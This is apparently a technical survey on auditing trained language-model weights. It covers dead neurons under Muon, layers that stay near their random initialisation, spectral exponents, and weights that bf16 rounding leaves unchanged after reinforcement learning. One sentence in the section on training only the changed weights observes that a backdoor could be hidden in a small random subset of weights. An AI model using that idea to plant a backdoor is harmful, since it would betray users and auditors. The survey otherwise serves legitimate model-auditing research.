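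A component counts as dead here if its gradient and its actual updates both stay small across training. A low gradient or small updates for a while wouldn't be enough, since useful components can have either. A dead neuron is therefore under-trained, whereas one that doesn't activate on a sample of text may not be. Neurons can be dead in this sense even with SwiGLU, which has no flat region that blocks the gradient.

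The group trained models with 340 million and 1.1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. After some instability early in training, the leverage scores settled into two clusters, one near $n/m$ and one near zero, with the dead neurons making up the cluster near zero. The same pattern appeared in models with squared ReLU, where the neurons with the lowest leverage collapsed early and stayed collapsed.

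To test the explanation, Dewulf and colleagues trained models with U-NorMuon, a variant that rescales the rows of a tall matrix's update to equal length. No neurons died, and the loss of the 340-million-weight model fell from 2.591 to 2.561. The rows of the momentum also became nearly equal in length, although U-NorMuon changes only the update calculated from them. This is good evidence for the feedback loop, because larger updates would not obviously have given the dead neurons ordinary gradients if the network simply had no use for them.

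### The audit of Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2

Rnj-1 is an open language model with 8.3 billion weights that Essential AI trained with Muon. Its developers haven't published the training data, so Dewulf and colleagues used text from four public datasets. They computed gradients on this text as if they were training the model, but kept the weights frozen. For 1,000 steps they added these gradients to a new momentum matrix. After every 100 steps they calculated the leverage scores and each neuron's average activation over those steps.

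They counted a neuron as dead if it met two conditions:

- its leverage was below 1% of the average $n/m$ in both the up and the gate matrix;
- its activation was below 5% of the median for its layer.

They chose these thresholds because they picked out the dead neurons in their own models.

Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 33.4 billion weights, also trained with Muon. Its first layer has an ordinary feed-forward block, and all later layers have experts. The counts were almost the same on every dataset:

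| Dataset | Dead in Rnj-1 (of 524,288) | Dead in Laguna-XS.2's first layer (of 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 5,633 | 2,341 |
| NemotronCC v2 (web text) | 5,628 | 2,340 |
| Nemotron-CC-Code (program code) | 5,626 | 2,340 |
| UltraData-Math (mathematics) | 5,627 | 2,338 |

Dead neurons make up 1.1% of all neurons in Rnj-1. They are mostly in the early layers, and make up less than 0.1% of each layer beyond layer 10. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28.6% of the neurons in the first layer are dead. In both models, over 99% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were dead on all four.

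Laguna-XS.2's experts also allowed a test of the theory. Each expert is narrow, so its input matrices have fewer rows than columns, and Muon should update all its neurons about equally. Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in the experts. Depth alone is unlikely to explain this, since Rnj-1 has dead neurons in several early layers, while Laguna-XS.2 has them only in the first. But the two models differ in many other ways.

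### What gradients from a finished model can show

The replay uses different text from training and keeps the weights fixed at their final values, so it doesn't recover the gradients from training. If the momentum coefficient was the usual 0.95, a gradient from 100 steps earlier counts for only 0.6% as much as a new one, so the 1,000 steps give about ten separate snapshots of the finished model.

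In the group's own training runs, the leverage scores hardly changed after the early stage, so a neuron with low leverage at the end had probably had low leverage for most of training. If Rnj-1 trained similarly, its snapshots are informative about its history. But Rnj-1 is much larger than the models used to choose the thresholds and has a different activation function, GeGLU. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the number of dead neurons depends strongly on model size and the scale of the starting weights, and they present the audit as preliminary.

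Unlike the raw gradient, leverage compares each neuron with the rest of its layer, so a model whose gradients have all become small doesn't look entirely dead. But a neuron that finishes learning before its neighbours can still look dead. This may explain why some neurons in Rnj-1's later layers had low leverage but large activations. The activation threshold keeps these neurons out of the count, but it wouldn't exclude a neuron that had finished learning and had a weak yet useful output.

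A specialised neuron could also meet both conditions. Suppose a neuron's output is ten times the layer's median on one token in 100,000 and zero on all others. Its root-mean-square activation is $10/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or about 3% of the median, which is under the threshold. The agreement between datasets makes it unlikely that many of the dead neurons are specialised in code or mathematics, but it is weaker evidence against specialisation in a language missing from all four datasets. In OPT, the early layers contained thousands of neurons that respond to just a few tokens.

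A more direct test, which Dewulf and colleagues do not report, would be to remove the 5,633 neurons and measure Rnj-1's loss on text in many languages. If the loss stayed the same, the neurons might still be redundant rather than under-trained. To tell which, an auditor would need checkpoints or Muon's stored momentum from different stages of training.

### Dead neurons without Muon

The comparison with U-NorMuon shows that Muon caused neurons to die in Dewulf and colleagues' own models. Muon's role in Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2 is less clear, because they didn't run the same audit on a model trained with AdamW. Meta trained OPT with AdamW, and over 70% of the neurons in some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter version never fired. That is a different definition of a dead neuron, but it shows that dead neurons can be concentrated in early layers without Muon.

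Rnj-1's overall share of 1.1% doesn't stand out either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of feed-forward neurons were nearly unused in a language model with 30 million weights trained with AdamW. That model is tiny, and the study measured use differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 28.6% share in Laguna-XS.2 is harder to dismiss, although it comes from a single layer.

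By another measure, models trained with Muon use their neurons better. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained models of the same design with different optimisers and feed-forward widths. They estimated the number of independent directions in which the activations varied, giving most weight to the strongest directions. For rare tokens, this number grew with the width $D$ roughly as $D^{0.44}$ under AdamW and $D^{1.02}$ under Muon, so doubling the number of neurons multiplied it by about 1.4 with AdamW and 2.0 with Muon.

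*NerVE* (2026) found a related difference in GPT-2 models with 160 million weights. The sums entering the neurons varied in more directions with Muon than with AdamW. With AdamW, they collapsed into few directions in the early layers, where Rnj-1's dead neurons are.

These findings are consistent with the audit, because a layer can have some dead neurons while the rest are more varied than they would have been under AdamW. Jha and Reagen also tested NorMuon, an earlier variant of Muon that evens out row sizes using a running average, and got an exponent of 1.04, almost the same as Muon's. If dead neurons had wasted much capacity in those models, NorMuon should have done noticeably better.

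### Aurora

A drawback of U-NorMuon is that rescaling the rows after setting the singular values to 1 changes the singular values again. For example, with three momentum rows of (1, 0) and one of (0, 0.1), rescaling each row to a length of 0.707 gives a step of 1.22 in the first direction and 0.71 in the second, instead of 1 in both.

Dewulf and colleagues designed Aurora to keep both the singular values and the row lengths equal. It rescales the rows, sets the singular values to 1, and repeats this two or three times. In the four-neuron example from the table, one full round gives every neuron a leverage of 0.50, which makes neuron 4's update seven times longer. No number of rounds can meet both conditions for the three identical rows just mentioned, but three rounds came close on real momentum from the 1.1-billion-weight model.

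No neurons died in the models trained with Aurora. At 1.1 billion weights, the model trained with Aurora averaged 57.2 on eight benchmarks, compared with 56.0 for the one trained with Muon. Almost all of the gain came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score rose from 29.7 to 38.8. The other seven scores changed by at most 2.7 points each, and those changes nearly cancelled out. Aurora's advantage in training loss grew as the feed-forward layers got wider, which fits the explanation because wider layers have taller matrices. On eight GPUs, training the larger model was less than 2% slower with Aurora than with Muon.

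### Later tests of the explanation

In October 2026 Zhang and Lin (2026), in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, tested which matrices benefit when an optimiser evens out their updates. They trained a model with 1.38 billion weights several times, applying NorMuon to different parts of it:

| Matrices trained with NorMuon | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None (plain Muon) | 2.3587 |
| Attention only | 2.3572 |
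| Feed-forward input only | 2.3448 |
| Feed-forward output only | 2.3463 |
| All | 2.3442 |

Evening out the feed-forward input matrices alone gave 96% of the improvement, as one would expect if neurons with small updates were the problem. Zhang and Lin got 86% from the output matrices alone by evening out the columns, each of which contains one neuron's outgoing weights. That suggests an optimiser can break the feedback loop at either end. Aurora reached 2.3435, a difference from NorMuon too small to mean much in single runs. The paper's main results are losses and benchmark scores, not counts of dead neurons, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

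Zhang and Lin also proved that evening out rows can be harmful, so small updates for some neurons are not always a fault. In the worst case, NorMuon needs more steps than Muon by a factor proportional to the number of rows. In their example, one row has a much larger gradient than the others, so making all rows equal turns the update away from the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On artificial problems where some rows needed far less change than others, NorMuon fell behind Muon as the number of rows grew.

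*Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic, JPMorgan, November 2026) disputes how much the feed-forward imbalance matters. The paper confirms, with a computer-checked proof, that the squared row lengths of a tall matrix's update equal its leverage scores. But in its model with 124 million weights, the standard deviation of the row lengths across feed-forward neurons was only 18% of the mean, so at most about 3% of a layer's neurons can have had no update at all. Splitting the feed-forward matrices into square blocks, which makes the updates more even, did not improve the loss.

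They found a larger imbalance, 43% of the mean, in attention. Their software stored the three square matrices for queries, keys and values as one tall matrix, and Muon updated it as a single matrix. Processing the three separately lowered the loss by 0.025. NorMuon improved the loss by 0.015 without that change, but by only 0.004 with it. To predict which rows Muon updated least, an auditor therefore needs to know how the developer's software grouped the matrices, which may not be clear from the released weights.

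Scale may explain much of the disagreement about feed-forward layers. Sengupta and colleagues trained on at most 100.7 million tokens, about a thousandth of what Dewulf and colleagues used. Zhang and Lin found that NorMuon lowered the loss by 0.006 in a model with 286 million weights and by 0.0145 in one with 1.38 billion, though they also trained the larger model for longer. They kept queries, keys and values separate throughout. Neither group repeated the audit of Rnj-1 or Laguna-XS.2.

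## Layers that stay close to their random starting point

The best way to tell whether a whole layer has barely changed is to compare it with its initial weights, if the developer saved them. Without those, an auditor can check how closely the layer resembles a random matrix. Comparing the layer's neurons with one another can't show whether the whole layer stayed close to its starting point.

### Resetting one layer at a time

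Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers and saved their initial weights. They then reset one layer to its initial weights, left the other layers as trained, and measured test error without retraining. In a second version, they gave the layer new random weights drawn from the same distribution as the initial ones.

In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, restoring the initial weights did great damage in the first layer and hardly any in the others. Fresh random weights reduced the network to guessing, whichever layer received them. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, repeated both resets on 100 larger digit networks, which had an average accuracy of 96.8% before any reset:

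| Layer reset | Points of accuracy lost with initial weights | Points lost with fresh random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Accuracy understates the importance of layers 3 to 5. Restoring their initial weights also raised the loss by 0.30 to 0.36, so the typical probability the network gave to the right digit fell by 26% to 30%. Training these layers had made the network more confident but rarely changed its answer. Average accuracy would also hide anything a layer does only on rare inputs.

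Zhang and colleagues found that resetting an upper layer to its initial weights did less harm in wider networks and more harm when the task was harder. They suggest that only a few layers of a large network need to learn when the task is easy. But layers that can be reset one at a time can't always be reset together. In a network with five hidden layers trained on digits, resetting all the layers above the first at once badly hurt performance. Resetting alternate layers worked much better, so about half of the layers could go back to their initial weights.

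### Why fresh random weights do more damage

During training, each layer adapts to the random values that the other layers started with. Suppose a weight starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.9, and the next layer has learned to use its output. Resetting the weight to 0.8 makes that output 11% too small, which may do little harm. Replacing it with a new random value of −0.6 reverses the output's sign. With hundreds of neurons, new random weights produce sums unrelated to the ones the next layer learned to use. A network that still works after a layer is reset to its initial weights, but fails when the layer gets new random ones, therefore still needs that layer, mostly for the particular random values it started with.

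In residual networks, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the blocks that withstood the initial reset also withstood fresh random weights. Each block adds its output to its input, and the input may be so much larger than the output that changing the block's weights has little effect. If a block withstands any random weights, the fact that it withstood the initial reset is no evidence that it stayed close to its starting point.

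Transformers, the usual design for language models, also have residual connections. Mason-Williams and colleagues reset single weight matrices in Pythia-1B, whose initial weights are public. The intact model correctly predicted 47.7% of the next tokens in a set of Wikipedia articles. Resetting the first feed-forward matrix of a layer reduced this to 33.3% on average with the initial weights and 32.2% with newly drawn random weights. Resetting the matrix that computes queries, keys and values in attention reduced it to 42.2% and 41.6%, respectively.

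Resetting the feed-forward matrices to their initial weights worked hardly any better than resetting them to fresh random ones. The initial weights should have done far better if the matrices had stayed close to their starting values, so nearly everything useful in those matrices must have come from training. The attention results are harder to interpret because neither reset did much damage.

### Blocks that never trained at all

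Zhang and colleagues also trained residual networks with most blocks frozen at their initial weights. In each group of blocks that work at the same image resolution, only the first block was trainable. For comparison, they trained networks without the frozen blocks. The table gives error rates in percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a harder set with a thousand classes.

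| Network and images | Fully trained | One block reset afterwards (average) | Blocks frozen during training | Blocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

On ImageNet, ResNet-152 did much better with frozen random blocks than without them. The trained blocks had evidently learned to use the random transformations around them, so deleting an untrained layer can hurt performance. ResNet-50, by contrast, did better without its frozen blocks.

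### How far the resettable layers had moved

Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer moved during training, using both the root-mean-square change of its weights and the largest change in any single weight. In the digit network, neither measure clearly matched which layers survived the reset. If resettable layers were simply under-trained, they should have moved less than the others.

In VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, the upper layers withstood the reset even though some of their weights had moved a long way. Their root-mean-square change was smaller than that of the lower layers, so the large changes must have been confined to relatively few weights. The journal version, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022), reports that resettable layers hardly change during training in many cases, which leaves some cases where a layer moved and could still be reset.

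In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay and batch normalisation, a few layers moved away from their starting point and then partly returned, ending training closer to it than they were after one pass through the data.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

Most developers don't publish initial weights, but the general properties of random matrices are well known. Take a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $N \ge M$, and compute the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the matrix amplifies one direction in its input. If the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then for large matrices the eigenvalues lie in the Marchenko-Pastur range:

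$$\sigma^2\left(1-\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows, 1,024 columns and unit variance, $M/N$ is 1/4 and the eigenvalue range is 0.25 to 2.25. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) calculate that chance should shift the upper edge by at most about 0.02 in the networks they examined, so an eigenvalue of 3 in this example would be strong evidence of learning.

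In one layer of a small network, the largest eigenvalue was about 3.2 before training. After training, several were well above that, the largest at about 7.2. The eigenvalues of large modern networks had no clear upper edge but a heavy tail, in which larger eigenvalues become gradually rarer. Cutting the batch size from 500 to 2 moved a small network from the random-looking pattern to the heavy-tailed one. Its accuracy on new images also improved as the batch size fell.

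Weight decay distorts the distance from the starting point but not this comparison. If decay halves every weight, all eigenvalues fall to a quarter of their size, and the spectrum still has the shape of a random matrix whose entries have a smaller variance.

A matrix that looks random may still have learned something narrow, because a small learned change can remain hidden. By a standard result for such matrices, adding a single new direction to the example above produces an eigenvalue outside the range only if that direction's strength exceeds about 0.71. For comparison, the strongest random direction has a strength of 1.5.

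### Martin and Mahoney's exponent

To describe the heavy tail with one number, Martin and Mahoney fit a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$ above some cut-off $\lambda_{\min}$. If $n$ eigenvalues lie above the cut-off, the standard estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}$$

If the logarithms of the largest eigenvalues, each divided by the cut-off, average 0.5, $\alpha$ is 3. A random matrix's eigenvalue spectrum has a sharp upper edge, so its largest eigenvalues are all close to the cut-off and these logarithms are small. If they average 0.1, $\alpha$ is 11.

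In this theory, an exponent between 2 and 6 indicates a well-trained layer, while lower values indicate overfitting and higher values indicate under-training. The limits vary, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) treats values above 4 as a sign of an under-trained, nearly random layer. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) derives a theoretical basis for the exponent and associates a value of exactly 2 with ideal learning.

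Good models tend to have low exponents. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) examined nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 network designs and found an exponent $\alpha$ between 2 and 4 in 70% to 80% of them. The exponent can also help in training. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) set each layer's learning rate based on the layer's spectrum, which lowered perplexity from 9.77 to 9.60 in a model with one billion weights and from 9.02 to 8.86 in one with three billion.

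In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), including Mahoney, concede that measures like $\alpha$ have lacked a rigorous statistical justification. They derive a related measure and show that it correlates with accuracy in image classifiers and two families of language models. At its best setting, this measure depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. But they compute it only from the final layer of each model, so they don't test whether a high $\alpha$ in an inner layer means that the layer was under-trained.

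### Can alpha identify an untrained layer?

The most basic problem is that the usual threshold for under-training, an exponent of 6, is far outside the range where the fitting method works reasonably well. Martin and Mahoney warn in their own paper that this range is only about 1.5 to 3.5. The shape of a matrix also affects its spectrum, a bias that *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) sets out to remove.

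Other studies found that a healthy exponent doesn't guarantee a good model. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared ordinary language models with versions that limit the size of activations instead of normalising them. In the largest pair, trained on 118 million tokens, the modified model had an exponent below 6 in 92% of its layers, compared with 64% for the ordinary model, but its validation loss was 28% higher. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) predicted the share of wrong labels in the training data almost perfectly from the tail of one layer's spectrum, but the prediction failed when training settings such as the learning rate varied.

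Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that $\alpha$ is unrelated to either performance or training. Their reset experiments support the claim about performance. Many reset layers had exponents far above 6 while the network's accuracy hardly changed, so $\alpha$ is a poor guide to how much a model depends on a layer.

When looking for untrained layers, though, a high exponent in a reset layer is the correct result, because the layer's weights are random. In Pythia-1B, the trained matrices averaged an $\alpha$ of 4.8, while the reset matrices averaged between 22 and 34, depending on their type. None of the reset matrices fell between 2 and 6. The exponent separated the two groups well, but the experiment didn't include matrices that had received only a little training.

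The $\alpha$ test works less well for smaller matrices. Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 random matrices with 512 rows and columns. The matrices had an average $\alpha$ of 11, but 16.6% fell between 2 and 6, so an auditor would mistake one untrained layer in six for a trained one. For a larger matrix from a vision transformer, the share was 8%.

The opposite error is also possible, because a layer can learn a great deal while its spectrum remains that of a random matrix. The group trained digit networks in which the eigenvalues of every layer stayed fixed, with $\alpha$ between 18 and 20, and only the eigenvectors could change. These networks reached 90% accuracy, about the same as networks with $\alpha$ fixed between 2 and 6. Ordinary training doesn't fix the eigenvalues in this way.

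### Weak deep layers in language models

The layers that a language model can spare are often the later ones. Sun and colleagues named this the "curse of depth" in 2025 and blamed it on Pre-LN, the placement of normalisation that *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes as the default in most large language models. Each layer normalises its input $x_l$, processes it with a function $F_l$, and adds the result to the original:

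$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l\bigl(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)\bigr)$$

Normalisation gives every $F_l$ an input of about the same size, so in a simplified model each layer also adds a vector of about the same size. If these vectors are independent and each has a variance of 1, the running total has a variance of $l$ after $l$ layers. Layer 4 then adds a vector half the size of the total, and layer 100 adds one a tenth of its size. In training, the total can grow faster than this. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of different depths and found that the deeper models had more variance at the last layer and less effective layers. When the total is very large, a deep layer's output is almost the same as its input.

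The best evidence that normalisation is responsible comes from *Mix-LN* (2024), which compares small language models that differ in where they normalise. With Pre-LN, removing almost any single layer after the first did little harm. With Post-LN, which normalises after the residual addition, the early layers were expendable but the last few were critical.

*Mix-LN* also reports that gradients shrink in the later layers with Pre-LN and in the early ones with Post-LN. The expendable layers in both designs are the ones with weak gradients, which suggests that they are under-trained. But optimisers such as Adam largely compensate for small gradients, so these layers may have moved as far from their starting point as the rest. A layer can also be expendable despite having learned a great deal, if it adds too little to the residual stream.

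### Making deep layers count

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$. *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, uses it to give deeper layers a proportional effect. In the simplified model above, layer $l$ now adds a variance of $1/l$, so the total variance after 100 layers is about 5 instead of 100. But the vector that layer 100 adds is then only 4% of the size of the total vector, down from 10% without scaling. Any benefit must therefore come from training, when the unscaled total can grow much faster than the simplified model assumes.

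The remedy also has limits. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs at up to 512 layers. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even when each design used its own best learning rate. Pre-LN models improved up to 256 layers but were worse at 512.

Two other approaches changed how models use their depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that, with or without LayerNorm Scaling, models rely more on their later layers when layers are added gradually during training. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) returned to Post-LN with a modified residual connection. They trained models with more than 1,000 layers and got better results than with Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024.

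### A transformer layer that could be deleted

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that every feed-forward neuron in the last layer of ViT-L/16, a transformer that classifies images, was dead, meaning that its activation never reached 0.01 on their test images. Deleting the whole layer didn't change the model's accuracy. In two related models, only 5% and 7% of the neurons in the corresponding layer were dead, and three convolutional networks had none.

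This layer's weights must have changed during training, because a layer with its initial random weights wouldn't be silent. About half of its neurons would typically have a positive input on any given image, and many would easily exceed 0.01. Weight decay may have shrunk the weights almost to zero because the layer received too little gradient to counteract it, or the gradients may have switched the neurons off.

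Weight norms would help distinguish these explanations, since decay alone would leave a very small matrix whose spectrum still looks random.

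## Weights left unchanged by reinforcement learning

Developers first pretrain a language model on ordinary text, then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on example answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training favours the better ones. A weight that hardly moved during reinforcement learning may have changed a great deal during pretraining, so it is under-trained only with respect to reinforcement learning. Developers rarely publish the initial weights needed to reset a layer, but some publish a model from before and after a later stage, so anyone can compare the two.

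### Comparing models before and after

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten pairs of model checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, covering seven algorithms. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two stored values differed by no more than 0.00001. By that measure, 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, which they summarise as reinforcement learning updating 5% to 30% of a model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the three models they checked.

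The paper uses "reinforcement learning" broadly. Only four of the ten pairs come from algorithms that sample new answers during training, such as GRPO, which scores several answers to the same question against one another. The other six come from methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers.

The range of 5% to 30% also depends on the tolerance. An appendix to the paper repeats the count with a tolerance a thousand times smaller, on a slightly different list of models. This is a selection:

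| Model after training | Algorithm | Changed by more than 0.00001 | Changed by more than 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 4.0% | 28.2% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 19.2% | 47.6% |
| Eurus 2 7B | PRIME | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | 46.8% | 49.6% |

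The looser tolerance misses changes in small weights. All these models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which small numbers lie closer together than large ones. Moving a weight below about 0.002 to the next available value changes it by less than 0.00001, which the looser tolerance counts as no change. With the stricter tolerance, the shares of changed weights in the appendix range from 12% to 50%.

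The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates were nearly full rank, so they altered each matrix in almost as many independent directions as possible. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random noise is also nearly full rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that a simple count of directions gave 97% of full rank for several fine-tuning updates and 99.6% for random noise. Measures that give more weight to the strongest directions separated the two much better.

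### Training only the changed weights

To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning. They set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the "subnetwork", the weights that had changed in the original run. The new models did slightly better than the originals. The DPO model averaged 41.9 on five tasks, compared with 40.3 originally, and the PRIME model averaged 72.2 on mathematics problems, compared with 69.8.

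In the new models, 94% of all weights matched the originals for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, which the paper also describes as nearly identical. Most of these weights matched because they were frozen at their starting values and the first run had hardly changed them. If these runs left as many weights unchanged as the published models in the table, about a third of the DPO subnetwork and two fifths of the PRIME subnetwork ended up with different values from the originals.

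All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but that tolerance is 200 times the learning rate. A weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to exceed it, so even the model from before this training might match almost as well.

The experiment also does not show that the subnetwork is special. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics and sorting tasks. They tried 20 random selections with almost no weights in common, and nearly all matched or beat full training. The runs needed a learning rate 100 times higher and collapsed more often, and performance fell sharply when only 0.01% of the weights could change. If backdoors are as easy to learn as these tasks, an attacker could put one in a small set of weights almost anywhere in the model.

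### How rounding hides an update

The main objection to calling the other weights untouched concerns the number format. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values near a weight $w$ is

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

which is about 0.00012 for a weight of 0.02. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of each weight in the 32-bit format fp32, applies the updates to that copy, and rounds it to bf16 to run the model. Suppose every update adds 0.000001. The fp32 copy moves at each step, but the bf16 value stays the same until the copy has moved half a gap, which takes about 61 steps. Before then, anyone comparing bf16 checkpoints would find no change in a weight that had received a gradient at every step.

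Rounding probably also explains the unchanged weights in the normalisation layers. These weights are often close to 1, where adjacent representable values are 0.004 to 0.008 apart, so they need much larger updates before the stored value changes.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients and stored values in five models with up to seven billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the stored bf16 values stayed the same. With their learning rate of 0.000003, a typical Adam step can change a weight's stored value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0008.

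In Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, the same GRPO updates to a 30-billion-weight model look very different depending on the format:

| Format | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|
| fp32 | 99.46% |
| fp16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| fp8 | 0.07% |

Nearly all of the model's expert weight matrices changed, even though a mixture-of-experts router could have left whole experts untouched. Over ten consecutive updates, 98% of these matrices changed in bf16 every time, and only 14, or 0.46%, never changed. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar gap between formats in Qwen3-8B, where only 1.27% of the weights that moved in fp32 also changed in bf16.

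The most direct test is to train again without bf16 rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor*, using fp32, and got models that performed identically but had no unchanged weights. Comparing saved bf16 checkpoints can't establish Mukherjee and colleagues' claim that about 70% of the weights in a PRIME run were untouched throughout.

### Why some weights stay unchanged to the end

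Rounding alone doesn't explain why a weight looks unchanged after thousands of steps, because the fp32 copy adds up the small updates. If 3,000 updates of 0.000001 all point the same way, the weight moves by 0.003, about 50 times the change needed to round a weight of 0.02 to a different value. If their directions are random, it typically moves by only $\sqrt{3000}\times 0.000001$, or 0.000055, which is just too little. Weights that look unchanged after a long run therefore had updates that were unusually small or largely cancelled out.

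Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, found some evidence of cancellation. In supervised fine-tuning, a new gradient pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the running average of earlier ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning, the similarity was −0.007, so the directions were essentially unrelated.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a test equivalent to checking whether two bf16 values are identical. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The difference therefore holds under a better test, although reinforcement learning can change far more than 30% of the weights. When the group raised the learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights changed too.

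They nevertheless argue that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates towards particular weights, and that rounding only makes the pattern more visible. Five runs with different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights. Of the weights in one block that changed in either of two runs, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When they rotated or rearranged some matrices without changing what the model computes, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

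Rotating a matrix doesn't separate Zhu and colleagues' explanation from rounding, because it also changes the size of each weight, and therefore how large an update must be to alter the stored value. They found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict. Runs that start from the same model have the same small weights, so rounding would produce some overlap in which weights change even if the updates weren't steered.

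Differences in learning rate may also explain much of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) looked up the learning rates used to train the models in the original comparison. The median for supervised fine-tuning was 0.000005, ten times the median for the other methods. They then trained small models to imitate larger ones, varying the learning rate and whether the small or the large model wrote the training text. At the lower rate, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed within 0.000001 of their starting values, compared with 52% to 60% at a rate five times higher. It made little difference which model wrote the text.

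That counts against the explanation Mukherjee and colleagues favoured, that weights change little when the training text resembles what the model would generate anyway. But the learning rate alone can't explain how many weights stay unchanged. One ORPO model had a higher rate (0.000008) than the supervised fine-tuning of Tulu 3 8B (0.000005), yet 77% of its weights were unchanged, compared with at most 15% in Tulu. The number of training steps and the size of the weights also matter, and these comparisons of published models don't control for them.

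The number of weights that change is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. In *Do We Need Adam?*, plain gradient descent matched AdamW's performance in reinforcement learning while changing fewer than 0.5% of the weights, whereas AdamW changed 8% to 13%.

### When the two copies behave differently

Rounding can also affect behaviour during training. In a logic-puzzle test in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a single update raised the accuracy of a model running in fp32 from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 version was still at 19% after three updates. The bf16 version usually generates the answers in reinforcement learning, and Gao and Gao estimate that it lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the fp32 copy.

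In some runs, the fp32 copy of the model scored 12 to 50 points below the bf16 version made from it, because training had rewarded the bf16 version's answers. An auditor who receives an fp32 checkpoint may therefore be testing a model that behaves differently from the one users get.

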